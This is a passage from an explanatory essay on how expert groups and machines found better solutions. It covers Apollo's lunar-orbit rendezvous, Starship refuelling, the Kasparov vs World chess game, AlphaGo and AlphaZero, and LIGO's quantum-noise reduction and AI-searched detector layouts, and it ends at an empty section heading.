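The rocket equation shows why this helps. Landing from lunar orbit and climbing back takes a Δv of about 3.9 km/s, and Apollo's engines there had an exhaust speed of about 3.05 km/s. Since e^(3.9/3.05) is about 3.6, every tonne that makes the round trip needs 2.6 tonnes of propellant, and every tonne left in orbit saves that much. The Saturn V weighed about 65 tonnes at launch for each tonne it sent towards the Moon, so saving 2.6 tonnes of propellant cut the launch weight by at least 170 tonnes.

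Lunar-orbit rendezvous nearly halved the mass that had to reach lunar orbit, even though a separate lander needs its own cabin, guidance and power. Wernher von Braun, who led NASA's rocket builders, doubted at first that the plan would save anything once these were counted. In rough figures from Apollo 11, the ship that stayed in lunar orbit weighed about 17 tonnes and the fuelled lander about 15, or 32 tonnes together. Taking the 17-tonne ship down to the surface and back would have needed 44 tonnes of propellant, for a total of 61 tonnes without landing legs. The reduction was a bigger gain than a perfect engine would give on the climb to Earth orbit.

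### How NASA came to accept the better plan

Several people had thought of this plan before NASA considered it. The Russian Yuri Kondratyuk described its essentials in 1916, and the British engineer H. E. Ross calculated in 1948 that it would cut the launch weight by a factor of 2.6. In early 1960 William Michael, at NASA's Langley centre in Virginia, found a saving of half or more without knowing of either man's work. Hansen notes that Michael's calculations weren't difficult. On the morning Michael first showed colleagues his figures, a team from the aircraft company Vought visited Langley and presented much the same idea.

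John Houbolt, a specialist in aircraft structures at Langley, became the plan's main advocate. In December 1960 he told NASA's leaders that it would reduce the payload a rocket had to lift from Earth by a factor of 2 to 2.5. Faget jumped up and announced, "His figures lie." During 1961 five NASA committees reported on how to reach the Moon, and none of them recommended Houbolt's plan:

- The first sent one member to Langley to ask whether the plan deserved attention, and he came back with a no. George Low, who chaired the committee, later blamed himself for relying on one man's opinion.
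- The second regarded rendezvous as risky and untried, and spent its time choosing a fuel for Nova, which was also untried.
- The third heard from a senior official that it should forget about rendezvous altogether. It ignored him, but it ranked Houbolt's plan below two forms of Earth-orbit rendezvous. The plan finished only slightly ahead of a scheme in which astronauts would land with empty tanks, find a fuel cache that NASA had sent earlier, and fuel a new ship for the trip home.
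- The fourth included Houbolt, but its chairman refused to discuss lunar orbit because it was outside the committee's remit.
- The fifth made the first full comparison and chose a mixture of the two kinds of rendezvous.

The opponents pointed out that nobody had ever brought two spacecraft together, and that a crew that failed to do so near the Moon would die there, whereas a crew in Earth orbit could come home. Houbolt replied that the other plans offered no rescue near the Moon either, and that a second cabin might serve as a lifeboat. Apollo 13's crew used their lander this way in 1970 after an oxygen tank exploded. Institutional interests also mattered, because von Braun's centre built the Saturn rockets and Earth-orbit rendezvous would use at least twice as many of them on each trip.

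In November 1961 Houbolt bypassed his superiors and sent a nine-page letter to Robert Seamans, NASA's second-ranking official, asking, "Do we want to go to the moon or not?" Seamans passed it on, and Joseph Shea, a newly hired systems engineer, had the plan studied properly. Meanwhile the spacecraft engineers, who were moving to Houston, had been trying to find a way to land the whole ship. The pilot needed to see the ground, so they tried a porch on the outside and a glass bubble on top, but neither worked. Faget came to think lunar-orbit rendezvous was the only sensible choice. Von Braun also changed his mind in June 1962, against the wishes of most of his staff, and NASA announced the decision on 11 July.

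The participants never agreed on how much credit Houbolt deserved. Robert Gilruth, who led the spacecraft engineers, claimed he had favoured the plan from the beginning and that NASA would have adopted it without Houbolt's efforts. But in September 1961 he had written to headquarters that rendezvous would make the mission less reliable. Seamans remembered Gilruth's group showing only disdain for the plan that year, and Low said Houbolt's letter brought it back into consideration. Low also thought Apollo would probably have failed with any other plan. Nobody can test that claim, but there is strong evidence that Houbolt hastened the decision.

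Groups are supposed to catch errors that individuals miss, and NASA caught this one 19 months after Houbolt's briefing. The delay had little to do with physics or with waiting for experiments. NASA chose the plan from calculations and design studies, more than three years before Project Gemini, its programme for practising rendezvous in Earth orbit, achieved its first rendezvous in December 1965. A mind that compared all the plans on their merits could have saved most of those 19 months, but it would still have needed a rocket of nearly 3,000 tonnes and people to build it.

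### What reuse and refuelling change

NASA is now trying to return to the Moon through its Artemis programme. Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and took four astronauts around the Moon and home. *It Is Rocket Science Part I* (Finegan, 2026) marked the launch that day by deriving the rocket equation. Artemis III is due to test docking in orbit in 2027, and Artemis IV is due to land in 2028 (Cuthbertson, *Elon Musk’s Starship may need 22 refuel missions to reach Moon*). SpaceX and Blue Origin are each developing a lander. NASA OIG, the agency's internal watchdog, says that NASA has committed nearly $7 billion to the landers since 2019 and expects to have spent over $18 billion by 2030.

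SpaceX's lander is a version of Starship, a very large rocket with two stages, both designed to be reusable. Starship first reached orbit in September 2026 (Wall, 2026, *Starship just reached orbit for the 1st time*). On 14 November, the upper stage returned after 14 orbits, and two mechanical arms on the launch tower caught it. *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions* (Greenwood, 2026) notes that SpaceX lost the booster on the same flight and has yet to show that a recovered ship can quickly fly again.

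Reuse makes a launch cheaper because the company does not throw away a rocket each time. It does not change the rocket equation, and it reduces the cargo a rocket can carry, because landing fuel and heat shields add weight. SpaceX's smaller Falcon 9 lifts at least a fifth less when its booster has to land. The company accepts this because reuse lets it fly far more often. According to a headline on Spaceflight Now's *NASA head urges new launcher for Blue Origin's moon landers* (2026), SpaceX made its fiftieth launch of the year for its Starlink satellite network on 30 May, an average of one every three days.

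Refuelling in orbit replaces one impossibly large rocket with several feasible ones. Suppose a lander weighs 100 tonnes empty and has methane engines with an exhaust speed of 3.7 km/s. Going from low Earth orbit to the Moon's surface and back up to lunar orbit takes a Δv of about 7.9 km/s, so the lander must leave Earth orbit at about 8.5 times its empty weight, with 750 tonnes of propellant. Doing the whole trip from the ground on one load of fuel would take 17.3 km/s. The ship would then have to start at more than 100 times its empty weight, or over 10,000 tonnes, even if its tanks weighed nothing. Refuelling doesn't reduce the total amount of propellant, because every tanker also burns fuel to lift itself.

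SpaceX plans to launch an orbiting fuel depot, fill it from tankers, and then send up the lander to refuel. *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need* (Dinner, 2026) reports that refuelling will happen in two separate orbits. Nobody knows how many tankers this will take. In October 2026, Charlie Precourt, a member of NASA's safety panel, estimated about 22, and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, answered that it would be six to eight. *Elon Musk Says Starship Needs Just 6–8 Refueling Launches to Reach Moon* (Thomas) quotes the manager of Artemis as saying that NASA did not expect as many as 22. But NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, described Musk's figure as Starship's "ultimate potential end state".

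Both estimates are compatible with the rocket equation. The 750 tonnes in the example would take eight tankers if each delivered 100 tonnes, and 22 if each delivered 35. Each tanker's delivery depends on how much Starship can lift and how much of the supercold methane and oxygen boils away before the transfer. Spacecraft have transferred ordinary propellants in orbit since 1978, but Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026) notes that nobody has moved hundreds of tonnes of supercold propellant between two ships. SpaceX hopes to make its first transfer between two Starships in early 2027. Better reasoning could narrow the estimates, but a measurement in orbit will probably narrow them more.

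The SpaceX plan combines ideas that competed in 1961. The lander will refuel in Earth orbit, as von Braun's engineers preferred, while the capsule that brings the crew home will wait in lunar orbit, as Houbolt proposed. The lander is about 15 storeys tall and will lower its crew by lift. Langley's engineers worried about direct ascent partly because it meant landing such a tall vehicle, but computers and sensors have improved enormously since then, so the height may no longer be a serious objection.

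Blue Origin has a smaller lander and proposes to reach the Moon with four launches of its New Glenn rocket and no refuelling in orbit. The other company's plan needs between eight and 24 launches, counting the depot and the lander, although both companies are working with the same equation and much the same chemistry. After a New Glenn exploded in 2026, NASA began looking for a different rocket to launch Blue Origin's first lander. NASA says it will use whichever company's lander is ready first.

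## Chess and Go: where numbers did not help and machines found more

On 21 June 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated chess player, began a game against anyone with an internet connection. Microsoft hosted it, and his opponents, the World Team, chose each move by vote. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. Apollo's 400,000 workers had divided a project among themselves, but the World Team had to make every decision together. Machines now play both chess and Go, an older board game from East Asia, far better than any human, so these games also show whether a different kind of player can find more under the same rules.

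### Kasparov against the World

Each side had a day to move. After each of Kasparov's moves, four young coaches hired by Microsoft each recommended a reply. Voters then had 18 hours to choose, and the move with the most votes was played even without a majority. Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, put the number of voters at about 5,000, presumably because most of the 50,000 did not vote on every move. They estimate that 90 to 95 per cent of voters saw only the coaches' suggestions. The rest met on an online bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people did most of the analysis that others respected.

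*The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999), which 15-year-old Irina Krush, one of the coaches, wrote with the chess master Kenneth Regan, describes where the best moves came from. Krush recalls finding the tenth move, which nobody had played before, while studying positions on an old pocket set. Alexander Khalifman, a Russian grandmaster who won a world championship while the game was going on, supplied the eighteenth. A forum member who called himself Yasha suggested the twenty-sixth, which won the vote by 42.61 per cent to 42.14. The English grandmaster Jonathan Speelman suggested the fifteenth, which he called his only input in his chess column for The Independent, *Games* (1999).

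Krush combined these contributions in a branching record of the analysis, which she updated as people on the forum proposed and refuted moves. Voters followed her recommendation on every move from the tenth to the fiftieth. By then each side had a king, a queen and a pawn or two, and the position was a draw with correct play.

The organisation then began to fail. On move 51 the forum's choice narrowly lost, and some people claimed to have stuffed the ballot. When Microsoft said this was impossible, a forum member showed it could be done by casting 5 per cent of a later vote himself. On move 58 Krush's recommendation arrived late because an email went astray, and an inferior move won. Disgusted voters then chose to give away their queen, and Microsoft cancelled that vote because of ballot-stuffing.

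Exhaustive computer analysis has since shown that the World Team could still have drawn after moves 51 and 52. The losing mistake was a pawn move on turn 54, which Krush and a majority of the experts' forum had recommended. Étienne Bacrot, another coach, had proposed a queen move that would have held the draw. The game was already lost when the email went missing. The decisive error therefore came from the best-informed people in the group rather than from the voting. Kasparov did not fully understand the position either. Marko and Haworth report that after the pawn move he needed up to 83 more moves to force checkmate, and that his analysis just after the game missed the way to win.

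Kasparov consulted two other grandmasters and read the World Team's forum, while his opponents used chess programs, so the contest was not a clean test of one mind against many. But the crowd played far better than its average member. In 1996 the former champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters, and Microsoft added the coaches and the forum to avoid a repeat. Better organisation brought the crowd close to Kasparov's level, though much of its strength came from a handful of grandmasters.

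### Why a move is hard to divide

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, each with about 35 replies, which makes 1,225 combinations. If 1,225 people divided these perfectly, the group could look one move further ahead for each side than one person could. Looking two moves further would take 1.5 million people. Good players dismiss most moves at a glance, which greatly reduces the number of people needed. If only three moves deserve attention each time, looking one move further takes nine people, and looking five moves further takes 59,049.

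Analysts can't divide the work on a chess position perfectly, because a move is only as good as the best reply to it. If one analyst overlooks a reply, everything the others have built on that line may be worthless. In the Apollo program, a document fixing bolt positions and voltages let two teams work separately for months. A chess position has no such stable boundary, since a bishop on one side of the board can determine what happens on the other.

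Averaging does not help either, because chess moves have no average. A hundred guesses at the weight of an ox can be meaningfully averaged, but a vote between a rook move and a pawn move can only choose one of them. If the voters favour one plan on one turn and another plan a few turns later, the result may be a sequence of moves that none of them would have played alone.

### When groups beat their best member

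Laboratory experiments show similarly mixed results. Among the older studies that AI Impacts surveyed, a 1938 experiment found that groups did better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. In a crossword, as in chess, each choice restricts the others. In a 1952 study of games like Twenty Questions, groups beat individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

Woolley and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups*, asked whether some groups are generally more capable, as some people are. They tested 699 people in groups of two to five. In the first study, 40 groups of three worked for up to five hours, and another 152 groups were tested later. Tasks included puzzles, negotiations, brainstorming and draughts against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and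 a single statistical factor, which they called c, captured this tendency. c correlated only weakly with the members' own intelligence. It rose with their average skill at reading emotions (a correlation of 0.26) and fell when a few people did most of the talking (−0.41).

Bates and Gupta (2016) challenged this in *Smart groups of smart people*. They note that individual IQ explained just 3 per cent of the differences in c in the original work, but about 80 per cent in their own three studies, with 312 people. They found no benefit from equal turn-taking. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed the earlier data and concluded that it gave little support for a general factor. The dispute is about whether a group's ability belongs to the group or simply to its members.

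Riedl and colleagues replied in 2021 with *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, which pooled 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found the general factor again, and the way members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. Their sample was much larger than the critics', though Woolley was one of the team. A reasonable reading is that the factor exists but Woolley's first study understated how much members' ability matters. Three meta-analyses that predate this dispute put the correlation between members' average IQ and their group's performance at 0.28.

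A group with a high c does well compared with other groups, but it may not do better than its cleverest member. Almaatouq and colleagues made that second comparison in *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (2021). They had 1,200 people assign students to rooms in a hall of residence under rules about who could live near whom. Adding students, rooms and rules made the task more complex without changing its nature. After testing everyone alone, they randomly assigned people to continue alone or in groups of three, and compared each group with three people working separately.

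On complex versions, the groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one. On simple versions they were not, because talking took more time than it saved. The groups also explored a wider range of solutions, but the highest-scoring individuals found solutions at least as good as theirs. In chess only the quality of the chosen move counts, so a group that is faster and more thorough than its best member may still lose to that member.

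### How AlphaGo learned

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board wins. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, relied on searching enormous numbers of positions and on rules of thumb from human experts. That approach worked badly in Go, where experts struggled to put into words why one position was better than another.

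DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google, solved this problem with neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers. The first version of its Go program, AlphaGo, learned to predict the next move from about 30 million positions in human games. It then played against earlier versions of itself and became more likely to choose moves that led to wins. A second network learned to estimate who would win from any position. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, by four games to one.

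AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games. It started with random moves and repeated four steps:

1. For a given position, the network produces a probability p for each legal move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.
2. A search tries out continuations. It spends most of its effort on moves that have a high p or have led to good positions so far, but it also samples neglected ones. After 1,600 trials, the program plays one of the moves the search visited most.
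3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. The program stores every position with the result z and the share π of visits that the search gave each move.
4. The program adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π ln p. The first term is large when the network misjudged who would win. The second is large when it gave low probabilities to moves that the search favoured.

The method works because the search chooses better moves than the network does by itself. Training brings the network's moves closer to those the search chose, and the improved network then makes the next search better. Nobody has to know what good play looks like, as long as the rules determine who won.

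After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee 100 games to 0. AlphaZero used nearly the same method for chess and overtook Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs, after about four hours of training. Groups of people built these machines. Twenty researchers wrote the paper on the first AlphaGo, and none of them was a professional Go player. They learned more about Go by building a new kind of searcher than by studying the game themselves.

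### What the professionals had missed

From the seventeenth century the Japanese government paid four schools to study and teach Go, and players passed down standard opening sequences for the corners. If many players studying over a long time were enough to exhaust a game, professionals should have had little left to discover.

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Teachers advised students to play on the third line for territory and on the fourth for influence over the centre. Pressing down from the fifth line seemed to give the opponent too much territory. The network that had learned from human games gave the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000, but AlphaGo's search found that it led to good positions. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, and AlphaGo won the game. *Bridging the human–AI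 knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) cites the move as a prominent example of knowledge that only a machine had.

A single move is weak evidence. Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo's network had also rated as very unlikely, so the machine overlooked strong moves too. The corner invasions are more convincing because they happened repeatedly. Players often open with a stone on the 4-4 point, which is on the fourth line from both edges of a corner. The opponent can invade underneath it at the 3-3 point and take the corner, but the first player gets a wall of stones facing the centre. Experts had long taught that this wall was worth more than the corner early in the game. A later version of AlphaGo, which won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals in the winter of 2016–17, sometimes invaded very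 early. Professionals copied this, and it soon became common in their games.

Go professionals may have missed the early invasion because they all learned from one another. In Derex and Boyd's experiment on partly connected groups, people who could see everyone's work settled too soon on the first good solution. Go professionals studied the same game records and standard sequences. A student who tried an early invasion and lost would probably have heard that the invasion was to blame.

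Most of what human experts believed about chess and Go was sound. They had found a large part of what there was to know, though they thought it was nearly all. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences before it dropped some of them for new ones. In chess, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could read many human concepts from the program's network, although it was trained without human games.

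### What people learned from the machines

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a strong Go program to compare the chances of winning after each human move with the chances after the program's own choice. Professionals made significantly better decisions once superhuman programs had appeared. They also played previously unseen moves more often, and the researchers found that these new moves became associated with better play.

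The timing suggests that the machines caused the improvement, but a before-and-after comparison cannot prove it. Professionals could also have memorised the programs' moves without understanding them, at least in the opening. Shin and colleagues write only that superhuman AI may have improved human decisions.

Schut and colleagues tried to teach AlphaZero's knowledge directly to people. AlphaZero represents each chess position as thousands of numbers. They searched for patterns in these numbers that were stronger along the line of play AlphaZero chose than along the lines it rejected. They wrote a pattern as a vector c and required c·z⁺ ≥ c·z⁻ at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the numbers for the chosen and the rejected line. Of the vectors that met this condition, they took the simplest, the one whose entries had the smallest sum of absolute values.

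The team first discarded the 97.6 per cent of these patterns that did not help an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero choose better moves in positions it had not seen. It then discarded 27.1 per cent of the remainder as already familiar, because patterns from grandmasters' games could account for them at least as well.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each tried puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

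| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempted the opponent to chase it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the cover around the enemy king, so White could later give up a queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not advanced.

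The study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from easier puzzles or from learning to expect strange answers. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but the spread across the concepts implies a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than they suggest. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, also reports that in the final round players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

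If the result holds up, people were capable of understanding some of the ideas they had missed, but the players lacked a way to find them. Even after the lesson, the players failed on more than half of the puzzles.

### Perfect play as a bound

Logic sets a hard limit on play, because no player, however intelligent, can beat perfect play. In principle, working backwards from the positions where the game is over would settle the result of every position, including the first. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a winning one. Anything else is a draw. Chess has far too many positions for any computer to finish this procedure.

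Computers have solved chess for every position with seven pieces or fewer, counting the kings. The results, stored in files called endgame tablebases, cover more than 400 trillion positions, including one in which the forced win takes 549 moves. No player can do better than the tablebases in these positions. They also settled the argument about Kasparov's game against the World Team. A superhuman mind playing for the World Team on move 50 could have saved the draw but could not have forced a win.

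Nobody has proved what the result of chess is with perfect play. It is very probably a draw, as it is in draughts, which researchers solved in 2007. When AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, it won 155, lost six and drew 839. Programs have improved since then, and the organisers of the leading computer tournament now start games from openings that favour one side, because the strongest programs would otherwise draw nearly every time.

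Because of these draws, even a perfect player could gain little. In the Elo system for rating chess players, a lead of d points corresponds to an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a draw as half a point. The table shows the lead a perfect player would have over a program that could never beat it.

| Games the perfect player wins | Its score, with the rest drawn | Its lead in Elo points |
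|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 191 |
| 10% | 55% | 35 |
| 2% | 51% | 7 |

The strongest chess programs are rated about 3,600, and the best humans about 2,850. The ratings are only roughly comparable because programs mostly play one another, but the gap is certainly hundreds of points. After centuries of study, humans still played far from perfectly, and programs have since made up much of the difference. Frequent draws between programs do not prove that they play perfectly, since two programs with the same weakness would never exploit it in each other. But programs with very different designs also draw most of their games, which makes a large shared weakness less likely.

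Perfect play looks further away in Go than in chess. Go's usual scoring rules do not allow draws, so draw rates can't show how close players are to it, but handicaps give a rough measure. In 2018 the program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, the top-ranked human, a two-stone handicap and won. Programs are not close to perfect either, and one that is superhuman in almost every position can have a flaw that an amateur can learn to exploit. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against one of the strongest programs by encircling stones in a way that another program had discovered by probing for mistakes.

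### Why games suit machines

Games are a favourable test for machines because a computer can reproduce them exactly. A game that AlphaGo Zero plays against itself is a real game of Go, while a simulated furnace or rocket always leaves something out. Both players can see every stone, so neither lacks the kind of information that Hayek thought no planner could collect. The rules also determine the winner, so nobody has to judge the result.

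Practice games also take very little time. AlphaGo Zero played about five million in three days, or 19 a second. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would finish about 180,000, so the program played as many games as about 27 people would in such careers. The computing cost money (AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its games), but no game had to wait for metal to cool or for a patient to recover. A company cannot repeat a product launch five million times to find out which decision was wrong, even if, as some people argue, corporate strategy resembles Go more than aircraft design does.

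## Gravitational-wave detectors: a quantum limit passed and designs that thousands of experts missed

On 14 September 2015, two detectors of the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) in the United States registered a tiny stretching and squeezing of space. The signal was a gravitational wave, a ripple in space and time, from two black holes that had spiralled together and merged about 1.3 billion years earlier, according to Caltech's *Ten years later LIGO is a black hole hunting machine*. Einstein had predicted such waves in 1916, but nobody had observed one directly before.

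AlphaZero could practise on a perfect copy of chess, but LIGO's builders had to work with real mirrors that shake, warm up and lose light. Quantum mechanics also seemed to set a minimum for the detector's noise, but LIGO has since gone below it. A computer search has also produced detector layouts that, in simulation, outperform the best human designs.

### Measuring a change smaller than a proton

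Each detector is L-shaped, with arms four kilometres long. A laser beam hits a half-reflecting mirror at the corner, which sends half of the light down each arm. Mirrors at the far ends reflect the light back, and the two beams recombine at the corner. The operators adjust the arms so that the beams almost cancel and very little light reaches the output sensor. A passing gravitational wave lengthens one arm and shortens the other, which changes how much the beams cancel and therefore how much light reaches the sensor. An instrument that compares light beams in this way is called an interferometer.

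Physicists measure the strength of a gravitational wave by its strain, the difference it makes between the lengths of a detector's two arms divided by the length of one arm. The 2015 signal had a peak strain of about 10⁻²¹. In a detector with four-kilometre arms, that is a difference of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, or roughly one four-hundredth of the width of a proton.

Reaching this precision took decades of separate inventions. *Generative Optical Design*, Caltech Experimental Gravity's account of its own work, starts the modern history with Rainer Weiss's 1972 concept for a laser detector. In the 1980s Ronald Drever proposed adding a second mirror to each arm. Light bounces between the two mirrors about 300 times, so a four-kilometre arm acts like one 1,200 kilometres long. Another mirror sends light heading back towards the laser into the detector again, which raises the power without a stronger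 laser. A further mirror at the output adjusts which frequencies the detector measures best.

In the 1980s and 1990s, people doubted that anyone could build a sensitive enough detector, and the summary of a LIGO talk describes those doubts as entirely legitimate (LIGO, 2024). Some obstacles emerged only during the work. The physicist Yuri Levin surprised the experimenters by calculating that heat would make the mirror coatings vibrate strongly enough to hide a signal. Construction began in 1994, and the first detection came more than 20 years later, after a four-year shutdown for upgrades (Quanta Magazine, *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*).

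The work needed many people because the noise has many sources, and reducing one helps only until another dominates. Lasers, vacuum pipes, coatings and the wires that hold the mirrors require different expertise, so specialists could work on them in parallel, as Apollo's contractors did.

### A floor made of light

Even if nothing in the detector vibrated, the light would limit the measurement, because the photons in a laser beam arrive at random. If N photons arrive on average in some interval, the actual number varies by about √N, so the relative error is 1/√N. Quadrupling the laser power halves this photon-counting noise.

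But photons also push on the mirrors. They arrive at random, so the push is uneven, and the unevenness grows as √N. Quadrupling the power therefore doubles this radiation-pressure noise. Using more light measures the mirrors' positions more precisely but also disturbs the mirrors more.

This trade-off follows from Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, as Jia, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Squeezing the quantum noise of a gravitational-wave detector*, show in three steps:

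1. Measuring a mirror's position to within Δx disturbs its momentum by at least ħ/(2Δx), where ħ is a constant of nature, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.
2. A mirror of mass m then drifts, and after a time t its position is uncertain by a further ħt/(2mΔx). The more precise the first measurement, the less anyone can predict the next.
3. The best repeatable measurement makes the two uncertainties equal, which gives Δx = √(ħt/2m).

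LIGO's mirrors weigh 40 kilograms each, but the motion LIGO measures behaves like that of a 10-kilogram mass. Over a hundredth of a second, the formula gives a standard quantum limit of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ metres, about one seven-thousandth of a proton's width.

In the detector, the total quantum noise power in the ideal case is

noise power = (limit/2) × (K + 1/K)

K measures how strongly the light and the mirrors affect each other, and is proportional to the laser power. The K term is radiation-pressure noise and the 1/K term is photon-counting noise. The table sets the limit to 1 and varies the power at a fixed frequency.

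| Laser power, relative to the best value | Radiation-pressure noise | Photon-counting noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 0.125 | 2 | 2.125 |
| ½ | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.125 | 2.125 |

No laser power brings the total below 1. The best power also depends on the frequency, because a heavy mirror responds more to slow pushes than to fast ones. With 260 kilowatts of light circulating in each arm, LIGO's two noise sources are equal at 37 hertz (cycles per second). Radiation pressure dominates below that frequency, and photon-counting noise dominates above it. Heavier mirrors or longer arms would lower the limit but not remove it. Mirrors four times as heavy would halve it, measured as strain.

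### How squeezed light went below it

Adding K and 1/K assumes that the errors in counting photons are uncorrelated with the pushes on the mirrors. If they are correlated, one can partly cancel the other, and the total can fall below 1.

Both kinds of noise come mainly from a faint fluctuation that leaks in through the detector's output port. Quantum theory predicts this fluctuation, called the vacuum, even in darkness. One component of it disturbs the timing of the light waves and appears as photon-counting noise, while the other disturbs their strength and pushes the mirrors. The uncertainty principle sets a minimum for the product of the two components but not for each separately, so an engineer can halve one if the other doubles. The result is called squeezed vacuum, and LIGO makes it with a crystal that turns green photons into correlated pairs of infrared ones.

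LIGO first injected vacuum squeezed the same way at every frequency, which reduced photon-counting noise but increased the noise from light pushing on the mirrors. In 2020, a team reported that a different kind of squeezing had brought the noise below the standard quantum limit between 30 and 50 hertz. But it increased the noise at all other frequencies and made the detector less sensitive overall.

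The solution was a filter cavity, a pair of mirrors 300 metres apart. Squeezed vacuum bounces off it before entering the detector, and the cavity shifts low frequencies differently from high ones. The squeezing then reduces the push on the detector's mirrors at low frequencies and the counting error at high frequencies.

Jia and colleagues found that, with the filter cavity in place, the quantum noise at LIGO's Louisiana detector was below the standard quantum limit between 35 and 75 hertz. The largest gap was 3 decibels, near 50 hertz, where the noise was half the limit in power, or about 71 per cent of it in strain. At around a thousand hertz, squeezing cut the noise by about half.

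They could not observe this gap directly because, below 100 hertz, ordinary noise from heat, vibration and electronics is twice as large as the quantum noise. They alternated 20-minute stretches with squeezing on and off, fitted a model to data from 11 settings of the squeezer, and subtracted the ordinary noise. The model's agreement with the data across so many settings makes the result convincing, but the detector's total noise at those frequencies remained above the limit. Because independent noises add as squares, removing all the quantum noise would lower the total by only about a tenth.

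The standard quantum limit is a clear example of a conditional limit. It follows from Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and the assumption that the light carries no correlations. LIGO's engineers passed the limit by dropping that assumption, without violating the uncertainty principle. The word "standard" is a hint that the limit depends on such an assumption, but anyone who saw only the formula could mistake it for a law of nature.

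Theorists had not made that mistake. William Unruh and Horace Yuen had published ways round the limit by 1983, and a group led by Jeff Kimble worked out the filter-cavity scheme in 2001. LIGO had it running more than 20 years later. A better mind might have had the idea sooner, but it would still have needed sources of squeezed light and mirrors that lose almost none of it. Ordinary vacuum replaces any light that is lost, so if a tenth is lost, the noise power cannot fall below a tenth of its unsqueezed value, however strong the squeezing. LIGO's current filter cavity is still not ideal, because its designers expected the two kinds of noise to balance at 59 hertz and they turned out to balance at 37.

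### A search through possible detectors

Every improvement from Weiss's concept to the filter cavity began when someone proposed a new arrangement of optical parts. Caltech Experimental Gravity estimates that people have explored perhaps ten fundamentally different layouts in 60 years. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari calculated in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023) that one laser, ten mirrors or beamsplitters (partly reflecting mirrors that divide a beam) and two sensors can be arranged in more than 100 million layouts. Each layout also has many adjustable values, such as distances and reflectivities.

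Searching layouts one by one would take too long, so the researchers designed an adjustable instrument that can imitate a huge range of detectors. It is a grid of cells, each with a beamsplitter or a one-way optical element in the middle and four mirrors around it. Laser light or squeezed vacuum enters on three sides, and a sensor on the fourth measures the output. Setting a mirror's reflectivity to zero lets all light through, which effectively removes the mirror from the design. A program can therefore change the layout gradually, calculating which way to adjust each setting. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable settings, and a five-by-five grid has 463.

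Their search program, Urania, works on a pool of thousands of designs:

1. It fills the pool with designs, most of them random.
2. A thousand parallel searches each pick a design, favouring the better ones, and alter it slightly at random so that it does not stay stuck on a mediocre solution.
3. Each search adjusts the knobs to lower the noise, which a standard simulator called Finesse calculates at 100 frequencies. Designs that put too much light on a mirror or sensor pay a penalty.
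4. A design that beats the one it came from replaces it.
5. A separate process removes parts that make no difference and puts the simplified designs into the pool.

The searches used about 1.5 million processor-hours, or about 170 years on a single processor. Progress came in jumps. A design would barely improve for a long time, and then the program would find a new strategy and exploit it fully.

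The team compared the results with LIGO Voyager, a proposed upgrade that would keep the four-kilometre arms. They first tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings separately for each range of frequencies, so a design needed a better layout, not just better settings, to beat it. Urania also had to stay within the limits on mirrors, laser power and squeezing that Voyager's designers had assumed.

### What the new layouts gain

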